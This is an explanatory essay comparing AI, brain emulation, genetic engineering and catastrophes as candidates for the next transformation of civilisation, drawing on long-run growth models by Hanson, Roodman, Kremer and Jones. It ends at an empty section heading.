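# What will transform civilisation next? Brain emulation, artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and catastrophes compared

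## What would count as the next transformative change?

For most of their history, humans foraged in wandering bands of a few dozen people. About 10,000 years ago, some of them began to farm. A few hundred years ago, first in Britain, people began to build an economy on engines, fuel and factories. Each change altered how nearly everyone lived and how fast the human economy grew. Economists, philosophers and forecasters have produced a small body of writing on what comes next. The usual candidates are computer copies of human brains, other kinds of artificial intelligence, genetic engineering, climate change, pandemics, nuclear war, and some technology that nobody has yet thought of.

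Farmers stayed in one place, which let them store food, own land and live in villages of several hundred people or more. Trade, organised war and inherited rank grew with the villages, and population rose far faster than it had among foragers. Individual farmers probably did worse than their ancestors, because they ate a narrower diet, caught more diseases and worked harder. Holden Karnofsky, a former co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, guesses on his blog Cold Takes that quality of life fell noticeably when farming arrived, and that more people came to live under hierarchy and slavery. He has to guess because there is hardly any data on quality of life from before 1700. The next great change may not be an improvement, even though the last one was.

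The Industrial Revolution is much better documented. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in democracies. All six change sharply soon after 1800. World life expectancy had probably stayed within a range of about five years before industry, then rose by about 36 years. World income per person, as estimated by the economist Brad DeLong, stayed between 90 and 200 dollars a year (at 1990 prices) until 1800 and reached 6,539 dollars by 2000. Some of the early estimates are very rough. The energy and war-making figures cover only the leading regions of East and West, and Muehlhauser found no long-run data on happiness or social ties. But the changes are so large that they would remain clear even if the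 early estimates were far off. If early incomes were actually twice DeLong's highest figure, the rise would still be sixteenfold.

### Growth, level and power

People who disagree about which candidate matters most are often measuring different things. One measure is whether the economy's growth rate rises or falls lastingly. Another is the level of output or population, which a single event can raise or lower once. The third is power, meaning who makes the decisions that shape the world, or what makes them if people no longer do.

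A change in an economy's growth rate has different long-run effects from a one-time change in its size. If an economy grows at 3% a year and a disaster destroys a tenth of its output without changing the growth rate, it regains its old size in less than four years. It then stays 10% below the path it would otherwise have followed. If instead nothing is destroyed and growth rises from 3% to 4%, hardly anyone would notice in the first year, but after a century the economy would be about 2.6 times as large as it would have been.

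The Black Death was a huge change by the level yardstick but a small one by the growth yardstick. Muehlhauser estimates that it killed about 9.7% of the world's population between 1345 and 1353, a larger share than any other event in his table of the deadliest catastrophes. Genghis Khan's conquests come next, at about 9.5%. Neither event appears to have caused a lasting change in the trend of world population or life expectancy.

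Early industrialisation raised the growth rate of incomes, but its effect on their level was small at first. Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living* cites estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that real income per person in Britain doubled between 1760 and 1860, which is growth of about 0.7% a year. An observer in 1780 who looked only at income levels would have had little reason to think anything historic was under way. A new technology that raised the growth rate could look just as modest in its first decade.

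Political power can shift without much change in economic output. Muehlhauser remarks that a global authoritarian government could count as a transformation for the worse even if it killed far fewer than a billion people. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that surveillance might irreversibly change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent, but that this would still fall far short of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The two cases differ in scale, since a single world government would be a bigger change than better surveillance in separate authoritarian states. The measures used to judge them also differ, and someone who cares chiefly about political freedom will rank surveillance much higher than someone who looks at economic growth.

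Farming and industry were transformative by every measure, so there was no need to choose between measures. Growth sped up, population and output rose, and the societies that adopted them came to dominate those that did not. A transformative change is therefore one that alters how people live and how fast the economy grows about as much as farming or industry did. A plague or a coup can qualify only if its effects are lasting and comparably large.

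A transformative change could also be for the worse. Muehlhauser describes a "reverse industrial revolution", in which human well-being falls back to its pre-industrial level or lower within a century or two. To guess how many deaths might cause one, he started from the First World War and the 1918 influenza, which together killed about 4.1% of the world's population and did not come close to transforming civilisation. He multiplied that share by four and rounded to 15%, or about 1.1 billion people. The multiplier is somewhat arbitrary, as he acknowledges. No event since industry began has killed even 5% of humanity so quickly, so we cannot locate the threshold from history.

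### The candidates

Whole brain emulation means making a computer model of one particular brain. Technicians would scan the brain finely enough to map all its neurons and the connections between them, a map called a connectome. A computer would then run a model that behaves as the original person would. The copy, called an "em", could do that person's work, and its owner could make another without raising and schooling a child for twenty years.

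Other artificial intelligence would reach similar abilities without copying anyone's brain. Forecasters pay most attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as skilled people, although the exact definition varies between surveys. It is unclear how quickly the effects would follow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might come after human-level AI, describes possibilities ranging from explosive change over months to slow shifts over decades.

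Genetic engineering would change workers instead of machines. In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than We Think*, the economist Tyler Cowen describes embryo selection as the simplest method, in which parents choose which embryo from in vitro fertilisation to implant based on its genes. To select for a trait such as height or intelligence, they would use a polygenic score, which predicts the trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Editing genes directly would go further than choosing among embryos.

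Climate change is the slowest of the destructive candidates, because greenhouse gases warm the planet over decades. The damage comes through heat, drought, storms and rising seas. Most of it would lower the level of output compared with a cooler world, rather than the rate of growth. To match the effect of industrialisation, warming would have to do something worse, such as making states or food supplies collapse so badly that growth stopped.

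Pandemics and nuclear war could cause their harm within months or a few years. The 1918 influenza killed about 3.3% of the world's population, on Muehlhauser's estimate, and an engineered pathogen might spread or kill more effectively. A nuclear war would destroy cities and industry directly, and smoke from the fires might ruin harvests far from the fighting. Forecasters commonly set the threshold for such events at the death of a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a question about deaths on that scale from any source. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise, defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. That threshold is lower than Muehlhauser's 15%, so an event could be a catastrophe in this sense and leave the long-run trend intact. The Black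 Death comes close to being an example.

An unforeseen technology is harder to discuss, since nobody can describe it, but it belongs among the candidates because any list reflects what its writers knew. A well-informed person in 1700, for example, would not have listed electricity supply.

Emulation, AI and genetic engineering could speed growth, because each would increase the number or ability of minds available for work and research. Climate change, pandemics and nuclear war would mainly be destructive. An unforeseen technology might do either. AI could also cause a catastrophe directly, a risk that the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panels about separately. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed developments other than AI that could transform the world, including advances in biology, very cheap clean energy, radically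 better manufacturing, pandemics and worst-case climate change. He thought that unexpectedly strong progress in AI could bring unexpectedly fast progress on almost any of them.

### Transformative AI

Karnofsky's post also introduced the term "transformative AI", and the habit of measuring future technologies against farming and industry owes a good deal to it. In his rough definition, transformative AI is AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which an AI system can satisfy in any of these ways:

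- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It could itself be the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

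None of this requires consciousness, or even AGI. A system that was superb at designing experiments and poor at everything else might qualify.

Karnofsky acknowledged that AI could meet one of his definitions without meeting the other. His rough definition concerns AI's effects on the world, while the detailed definition's tests for science and jobs concern what AI is able to do. If AI could do half the world's paid work but law, habit or slow investment kept most people in their jobs, it would meet the detailed definition years before any jump in growth. A forecast of transformative AI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the forecaster meant.

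The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), published at Stanford, credits Karnofsky with a definition of transformative AI that includes a transition "over a much shorter time period" than the earlier revolutions took. Neither of his versions has that condition. More often, people take the term to mean a smaller change than he intended. Muehlhauser wrote a short note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, because most people who encountered the definition mistakenly took it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. Open Philanthropy meant a change larger than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars, judged by the same six measures of human welfare and capacity.

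### The Technological Richter Scale

The statistician and writer Nate Silver gives a ranking with more steps, the ten-level Technological Richter Scale, in his book *On the Edge*. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces Silver's account of every level. The scale is logarithmic, so a technology at one level has about ten times the impact of one at the level below, and the higher levels are correspondingly rare. The lowest level is a half-formed thought in the shower, and level 6 ranges from Post-it notes to the video recorder.

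Forecasters now use the upper levels to say how much impact they expect AI to have. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented the scale to several hundred experts, with examples slightly different from Silver's.

| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples | Examples that Murphy and colleagues gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media | Credit cards, social media |
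| 8 | Technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, arguably nuclear weapons | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking the dominant position from humans | The rise of humans |

A transformative change would rank at level 9 or above. The match is only approximate, because level 9 also includes the printing press, and Muehlhauser's charts show nothing comparable to the Industrial Revolution earlier in recorded history.

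Silver's examples also use different criteria. Agriculture rates a 9 because it changed how people lived and how fast their numbers grew. Nuclear weapons rate a 9, by his account, because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, even though people under a superpower's protection may notice little effect on daily life. His example at level 10 is a transfer of power. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a technology and still rate it a level apart, a tenfold difference on a logarithmic scale.

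Mowshowitz disagrees with some of the placements (he would move blockchain from the 7s to a low 6 at best). He also doubts that levels 9 and 10 are separate for AI, because he thinks an AI that reached level 9 would be hard to stop from reaching level 10. Murphy and colleagues told their panel that nobody would ever score the question, because the answer is inherently subjective. The ratings are most useful for tracking changes in opinion, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeats the question for that purpose. Its experts still considered level 8 the most likely outcome for AI by 2040. The scale covers only technologies, so it leaves out natural pandemics.

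### The assumption that growth continues

Comparisons of these candidates usually assume that the world economy will keep growing, which rules out disasters that would end growth without weighing how likely they are. But in his later series *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky argues that people should expect stagnation, explosive growth or collapse rather than steady growth.

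## What do past transitions suggest about the next one?

Growth has sped up enormously before, which is one reason to take explosive growth seriously. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divides the human past into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at roughly regular intervals. He forecasts that if the next change of mode resembles the earlier ones, the world economy will double in weeks. The main rival view is that growth sped up more or less continuously, without distinct modes, as the economy got bigger. Taken literally, the equation that describes this growth implies that output becomes infinite around the middle of this century.

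### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) begins with DeLong's estimates of world output since one million BCE. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones that reach back to two million BCE, then looked for a few steady growth rates that would reproduce the whole curve.

He gave the argument in its simplest form in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Over about two million years of foraging, the population rose from roughly 10,000 to 4 million. That is a 400-fold increase, or nearly nine doublings, so at a steady pace each doubling took about a quarter of a million years. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, and industrial output doubles about every 15. (Population can stand in for output in the first two eras because most people lived close to subsistence.)

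| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson then supposes that the next transition will multiply the growth rate by between 60 and 250. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by these factors gives a new doubling time of about three weeks to three months, but the 2008 article gives "a week to a month". The difference probably comes from the older paper, whose preferred fit has the industrial economy still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by the same factors gives about nine days to five and a half weeks, close to the article's range. By 2016 Hanson was writing of a doubling every few weeks or months, which agrees with the calculation from 15 years.

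The paper fits past growth in two ways, with similar average errors (1.8% and 1.7%) but much less similar forecasts. The first fit adds four exponential curves together. The second, which Hanson prefers, combines three curves and lets each transition be sudden or gradual. In that version, farming displaced foraging abruptly, which makes sense if the two competed for land and labour, while industry took over slowly because it also made farming more productive. The four-curve fit allows a next doubling time of anything from about two and a half weeks to four years, depending on which past speed-up is repeated, while the three-curve fit gives 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. This narrower range comes almost entirely from the choice of model. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short announcement of the idea from June 1998, had put the range at one month to four years.

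Hanson suggests that economies have distinct growth modes because some ways of growing are impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. A new mode would start as a small sector growing much faster than everything around it. Most such sectors slow down when they reach the limits of the wider economy, but very occasionally one transforms the economy and keeps growing at its own pace. Farming populations grew for several thousand years before they made up most of the world total. Hanson points to science as the equivalent for industry. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

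### Dating the next transition

Hanson gets his dates by counting doublings. If eras end after similar numbers of doublings, the next transition is overdue, because industry had already doubled ten times by 2008, more than either foraging or farming did. He also compares industry with the period before humans appeared, when the largest animal brains doubled in size about 16 times in 550 million years. An industrial era of 16 doublings would end around 2075, according to the article.

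That date does not follow from the article's own figures either. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take 90 years, from 2008 to 2098. The earlier date again seems to come from the preferred fit, in which growth is still accelerating and the comparison with brains gives 2072. But the choice of measure matters more than this discrepancy. Hanson's paper yields dates from 1963 to 2162 across the two fits and the different ways of counting, and he concedes that brain size is not obviously a measure of output.

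Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The four-curve version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it placed the industrial transition about forty years too late. Its estimate of the eventual doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years it gave with the full data, so he concluded that the method is better at predicting growth rates than dates. But both doubling times are estimates from the same model, and nobody has yet observed a world economy that doubles every six years.

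### Growth that accelerates smoothly

The rival reading starts from the fact that ideas can be shared without being used up. Any number of farmers can use the same method of crop rotation at once, whereas only one can use a given plough. A larger population has more people to think of such methods, and better methods feed a larger population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built this loop into a model in which the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. He found support for it in world population estimates and in a comparison of societies that had no contact with one another, where those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change.

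David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a more general version to world output. Leaving out random shocks and a small term for depreciation, it is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. Kremer's case is B = 1. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55.

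Any value of B above zero produces infinity at a finite date. The reason is easiest to see when B = 1. Each doubling of output then doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, then 12.5, and however many terms one adds, the total never passes 200 years. An unlimited number of doublings therefore fits inside two centuries. With B = 0.55 each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, and the sum is still finite. Solving the equation gives the time remaining:

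time to infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Roodman's full model, with random shocks included, puts the median date at 2047. Other choices of data move it to 2041 or 2060.

In a companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he treats the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation stops being accurate before that point, since new methods take time to spread and the sun supplies limited energy. But he argues that accelerating growth has better theoretical support than steady growth. Standard models produce a constant growth rate because economists assume that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. If a richer society can instead invest more in technology, as real ones do, growth speeds up. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and reinvests its output in all four. Output rises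 from 1 to 4 in the first generation and to 36 in the second.

### What the slowdown does to the curve

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted an earlier version of this equation to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and found that the population would become infinite late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. They chose Friday 13 November as the exact date, evidently as a joke. The fit was good, with typical errors of about 7%, and they calculated that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years. The Complexity Science Hub timed its *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, in Vienna, to discuss the prediction as it fell due.

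Population was far below the curve well before that date. The formula gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, because richer families chose to have fewer children. That weakened one link in Kremer's loop, which would weaken further if population began to shrink.

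World output has stayed closer to the curve than population has, but it too has fallen behind. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. At that rate, with B = 0.55, the formula predicts output becoming infinite about 50 years after 2019, in the late 2060s. A date of 2047 would have required growth of roughly 6.5% a year in 2019. If the growth rate stays constant, the predicted time remaining does too, so the date moves one year later every year.

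The recent slowdown may refute smooth acceleration or only interrupt it. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and half a century is short beside twelve thousand years. But he also tested whether the model's errors look like chance. For each date, he fitted the model to earlier data only and checked where actual output fell in the range of predictions. Output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and it has been persistently low since 1960. If the model were right, its errors would be scattered, but they come in runs, with growth faster than predicted during industrialisation and slower afterwards. This is roughly what one would expect if industry brought a distinct change of pace followed by a new steady rate.

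That favours Hanson's general picture, though not his preferred numbers. In his three-curve fit, the industrial contribution overtakes the older economy in 2020, when output should be doubling about every twelve and a half years and growth should still be accelerating. But the most recent doubling took 19 years. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because DeLong's series counts some improvements that Roodman's leaves out, but this explains only part of the difference.

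### How good are the numbers?

Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so it has to be estimated. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by 400 dollars each, the historian Angus Maddison's allowance for bare subsistence. Estimates of ancient output therefore depend mostly on estimates of population, which are weak. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reviews six datasets and calls the method behind all of them "educated guess-work". Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas supplies many of the numbers that others reuse, jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky".

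The most thorough critique of the data is Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. His own regression on population up to 1700 gave an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes both steady exponential growth and marked acceleration. He concluded that growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend.

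Hanson's numbers are no more reliable. His starting figure of 10,000 people comes from genetic evidence. Roodman points out that this evidence measures the breeding population that modern humans descend from, not everyone alive at the time. If ten times as many people were alive, the population doubled about five times during the foraging era instead of nine, and farming sped up growth by a factor of more than 400 instead of 250. Hanson's other prehistoric figure, half a million people, comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the paper's population density by its land area and got 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error.

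The modern figures also depend on judgement. DeLong (1998) multiplied growth in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four to account for goods that did not exist before. He called the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary. A factor of four is two doublings, so the adjustment could account for two of the ten doublings that Hanson assigns to industry.

### How many eras are there?

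Even with perfect data, Hanson would have only two speed-ups between human economies to work from. If he is right that each is a random draw from one fixed distribution, the chance that a third draw lands between the first two is only one in three, so his range of 60 to 250 would more likely than not miss the next transition. Adding the change from brain growth to foraging gives a third case, but it requires comparing the growth of brains with the growth of economies.

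The count also depends on where one places the breaks between eras. Hanson's four-curve fit adds a mode with a 58-year doubling time, dominant from 1730 to 1903, which he regards as a by-product of a gradual transition. Counting it as a real era gives recent speed-ups of about 15 and 4 instead of 60, and a next doubling time of one to four years. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, places the breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and disputes that growth within an era is exponential. His evidence suggests that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year, rather than a fixed percentage, until a break raises the amount. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found the same in data from many countries. Productivity is only one part of total output, but it is the most important part, and if these papers are right, the steady doubling that defines a growth mode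 describes it poorly.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued the opposing case in an exchange with Garfinkel. He accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to use, but said that three separate exponentials need more parameters than one accelerating curve and fit the period since 1500, where the data are best, very badly. If the ancient figures are worthless, he argued, we should default to the simpler model. Garfinkel replied that foragers, farmers and industrial workers lived in different kinds of economy. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital, for instance, and farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals. He added that the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas probably increased Old World populations after 1500, and that this one-off event makes those centuries a poor test of either model. Among the alternatives to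 smooth acceleration, he prefers one that is less tidy than Hanson's, in which growth was irregular within each era and stayed under a rough ceiling that later rose.

Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the evidence, since fitting a simple curve to invented data points does little to support it. However, the choice between the two readings matters less for the future than the heated exchange suggests. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman said he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, possibly all of them now past. He also observed that Hanson's modes would lead to a singularity too if they kept arriving on schedule, because each would be far shorter than the one before.

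### What remains of the pattern

The industrial acceleration is beyond serious dispute, and an earlier one with farming is very likely, though it may have happened separately in different regions. Two such accelerations show that growth need not continue at the rates of the past century. Karnofsky argues in *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes) that another acceleration is plausible on either reading, but grants that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. Garfinkel is more cautious, concluding that an explosion is less likely than the smooth curve had made it seem. Both can be right, and neither position supports predicting that the next acceleration will come in a particular decade or that the economy will double in weeks.

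The pattern also doesn't show what causes a transition. Hanson's and Roodman's equations contain output, time and a few constants, so they would be the same whatever came next. Hanson favours brain emulation because it could supply cheap copies of skilled workers, and Roodman thinks AI is the most likely route, but neither derives that judgement from his model. Even the direction of change is uncertain. When Roodman added to his model a stock of natural resources that the economy uses up as it grows, output took off as before and then collapsed to zero.

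## What follows from assuming that growth continues?

A forecast that assumes continued growth is conditional, meaning that its probabilities apply only if growth continues. It excludes every future in which a disaster ends growth or growth fades. The probabilities of the remaining futures must still add up to 100%, so each one rises. The assumption therefore makes technologies more likely to transform civilisation and catastrophes less likely to, before any evidence about either is considered.

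The probabilities in this table are fictitious and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| What happens by 2100 | With no assumption | If growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| AI transforms the economy | 24% | 40% |
| Brain emulation transforms it | 3% | 5% |
| Genetic engineering transforms it | 3% | 5% |
| An unforeseen technology transforms it | 6% | 10% |
| Growth continues without a transformation | 24% | 40% |
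| Growth fades into stagnation | 25% | 0% |
| A catastrophe ends growth | 15% | 0% |

Growth continues in the top five rows, which add up to 60%. Dividing each of them by 0.6 gives the right-hand column. AI is eight times as likely as brain emulation in both columns, so the assumption doesn't change how these two technologies compare. But it changes the odds of AI against catastrophe from 24:15 to 40:0.

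Someone who only wants to know which technology to prepare for can reasonably ask the conditional question. But the 40% is higher than the overall chance that AI will transform the economy, which is 40% multiplied by the probability that growth continues. A reader who puts that probability at 90% gets 36%, and one who puts it at 60% gets 24%.

In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson begins his forecast of a faster growth mode with the condition "if past trends continue". He has since come to doubt that they will. A catastrophe could end growth, but his doubt concerns a slower cause involving the supply of people who produce new ideas.

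### Ideas are getting harder to find

Sustained growth in income per person depends on new ideas, and each new idea seems to take more research than the last. The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, describes the process with this equation:

growth rate of knowledge = α × N^λ / A^β

N is the number of people producing ideas, A is the stock of knowledge, and α is a constant. If λ is below 1, people partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number produces less than twice the results. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. If β were zero, a fixed number of people could keep knowledge growing at a steady percentage for ever.

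In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues used a range of case studies to estimate β at about 3 if λ is 1, and about 2 if λ is three quarters. In Jones's version of the model, income per person is proportional to knowledge. Each time income doubles, keeping growth at the same rate therefore takes eight times as many people with β at 3 and λ at 1, or about six times as many with the other pair of values.

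Rich countries have met this rising requirement partly in ways that they cannot repeat indefinitely. For example, they can move a larger share of their people into research, but that share cannot exceed 100%. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights an accounting exercise by Jones that attributes about 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s to such temporary sources. If this is right, another century of 2% growth would need new sources to replace most of the old ones.

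### What happens if the population shrinks

The lasting source of extra researchers has been population growth. Jones asks what happens if population instead falls at a constant rate, η. For simplicity he lets everyone produce ideas while they work, so N is the whole population. Each generation then adds less knowledge than the one before, and income per person approaches a ceiling:

final income / present income = (1 + g / (γ × η))^(γ/λ)

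Here g is the present growth rate of income per person, and γ equals λ/β. If incomes are growing by 1% a year and the population is shrinking by 1% a year, the ceiling is only 60% to 90% above present income, based on Bloom's estimates. Even if ideas never became harder to find, income would level off at about 2.7 times its present value, which steady 1% growth would reach in a century. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stop rising while the population shrinks.

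Growth in income per person would fade gradually. With β at 3, the equation implies that it falls from 1% a year to about 0.28% after fifty years and 0.13% after a hundred. Jones gives 85 to 133 years for knowledge to rise halfway to its ceiling, but those figures match a population falling by 0.5% a year. For the 1% decline in his main example, his formula gives about 49 to 73 years. Total output would shrink almost from the start, since population would be falling faster than income per person was rising. People could therefore keep getting richer for decades while total output, the measure that matters for growth modes, was falling.

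Fertility is already low enough to make such a decline plausible. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. In the 2019 United Nations figures that Jones used, the rate was 1.7 for China and for high-income countries as a group, 1.4 for Japan, and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, interviewed by Derek Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, puts Thailand at 0.8. He thinks world fertility fell below replacement for the first time in 2023, and that population will peak in about 30 years if the trend continues. According to Asia Times, he has pointed out that statistical agencies keep revising their fertility figures downwards.

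If generations are 30 years apart, a lasting fertility rate of about 1.55 children per woman would eventually shrink a population by 1% a year. Many countries are already below that rate. But the usual measure of fertility combines the birth rates of women of different ages in a single period, and nobody will know for decades how many children today's young women will have.

Jones writes that his results are "not a forecast". They depend on the population shrinking indefinitely. If it instead settled at, say, two billion, people would keep finding ideas and incomes would rise without limit, although ever more slowly. Groups with high fertility might also come to outnumber the rest. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have recently averaged more than seven children. The world could also find more researchers without having more people, because China and India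 have so far used little of their scientific talent and barriers have kept many women from becoming inventors. The extra researchers would delay the ceiling, perhaps by a long time, but would not remove it.

Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. Jones assumes that people never lose knowledge. If knowledge decayed at a steady rate, living standards would fall as the population shrank. Tasmania's small, isolated population did lose technologies over thousands of years.

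Waiting could make the problem harder to fix. Jones also works out what an ideal planner would do if they valued additional people both for themselves and for their ideas. A planner who takes over early raises fertility, and growth continues. If the planner takes over late, a small population has already inherited a great deal of knowledge, so another child adds little to it and there is less reason to raise fertility. In Jones's example, once productivity growth has dropped to about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet.

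### Hanson's revised forecast

Hanson drew the more drastic conclusion that a shrinking population would shrink the world economy and quickly halt innovation. The blog Managerial Econ quoted this argument in *Declining fertility rates* in October 2023. He assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the economy, so innovation falls with total output even if individuals are still getting richer.

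In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he estimates how much innovation is left. He supposes that the economy grows for another 30 years and then declines for ever. A declining economy produces a finite total, however long it lasts, because each period adds less than the one before. Hanson asks how long a growing economy would take to produce the same total:

T = D × log2(1 + H/D)

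D is the doubling time of the growing economy and H is the halving time of the declining one. He sets D at 23.9 years, the average since 1980. If fertility settles at 1.48, population halves about every 60 years, and T comes to 43 years. Adding the initial 30 years gives about 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. The total is 58 years with a halving time of 30 years, and 92 years with a halving time of 120.

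This reverses the order of events in his earlier work. He had expected the industrial era to end in a much faster growth mode, possibly around 2075. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he says that his default expectation is now a "several century economic decline and innovation pause" beginning in about 40 years. At 23.9 years per doubling, 58 to 92 years of innovation amount to between two and a half and four more doublings, which would leave industry short of the 16 doublings behind the earlier date. (The comparison is loose, because the two counts measure output differently.)

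Human-level AI could still arrive first, but Hanson gave that only an outside chance. In September 2019 he had told the research group AI Impacts that it was at least a century away, and perhaps several (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*). If so, the transition would have to wait until growth resumed, which Hanson expects once insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, have repopulated the world. These groups would probably discard many present-day values and innovations along the way.

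Hanson regards low fertility as one symptom of what he calls cultural drift. Until a few centuries ago, the world had many distinct cultures that changed slowly, and those with harmful customs tended to lose out to others. In *AI is Acceleration*, a later post, he argues that competition between firms still weeds out bad practices at work, but that little now does the same for parenting, friendship or government. Customs in those areas change quickly and face weak selection, so a society can drift into customs it cannot sustain. This would explain why low fertility is hard to reverse. Hanson thinks that large enough payments to parents would raise it, but doubts that elites would accept the effects on things they value, such as long schooling and gender equality.

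The evidence for a slowdown is much better than the evidence for a pause lasting centuries. In Jones's model, for instance, growth in living standards fades over several generations. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that a tiny share of people in a few countries has always done most of the innovating, so better education and institutions could make up for a smaller population. Someone, evidently Hanson, replied that governments and firms have long tried to improve such things, with limited success. That is a fair answer about the past, but it does not show that innovation must fall in proportion to output. Cultural drift is even more speculative. It could explain falling birth rates, but so could several more ordinary causes, including the cost of housing and childcare.

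### Steady growth has a physical limit too

Karnofsky doubts the assumption for the opposite reason, that growth is too fast to last. In his series on Cold Takes, he adapts a calculation from one of Hanson's older posts. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

times its present size. The mass of the Milky Way, on a high estimate, is 4.5 trillion times that of the sun. If all of it were hydrogen, the lightest element, the galaxy would contain about 5 × 10^69 atoms. Nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in 8,200 years without far exceeding the speed of light. Every atom within reach would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's whole world economy.

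Economic value can grow without using more matter, so the calculation does not strictly prove that growth must stop. A better medicine, for example, can be worth more than an older one without containing more atoms. Karnofsky grants that some technology might support several world economies per atom, but thinks it much more likely that people will run out of new insights and resources first. He also cites a calculation for energy, which is less open to this kind of objection. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal the sun's total output within 1,400 years and that of all the stars in the galaxy combined within 2,500.

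These limits are too distant to constrain growth this century if it continues at 2% a year. After a hundred years the economy would be about seven times as large, which requires nothing astronomical. Faster growth would reach the limits sooner. Karnofsky estimates that an economy that doubled every year would do so within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20. After a transition of the kind Hanson once expected, growth would therefore have to slow greatly within a few decades.

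### Could AI replace the missing researchers?

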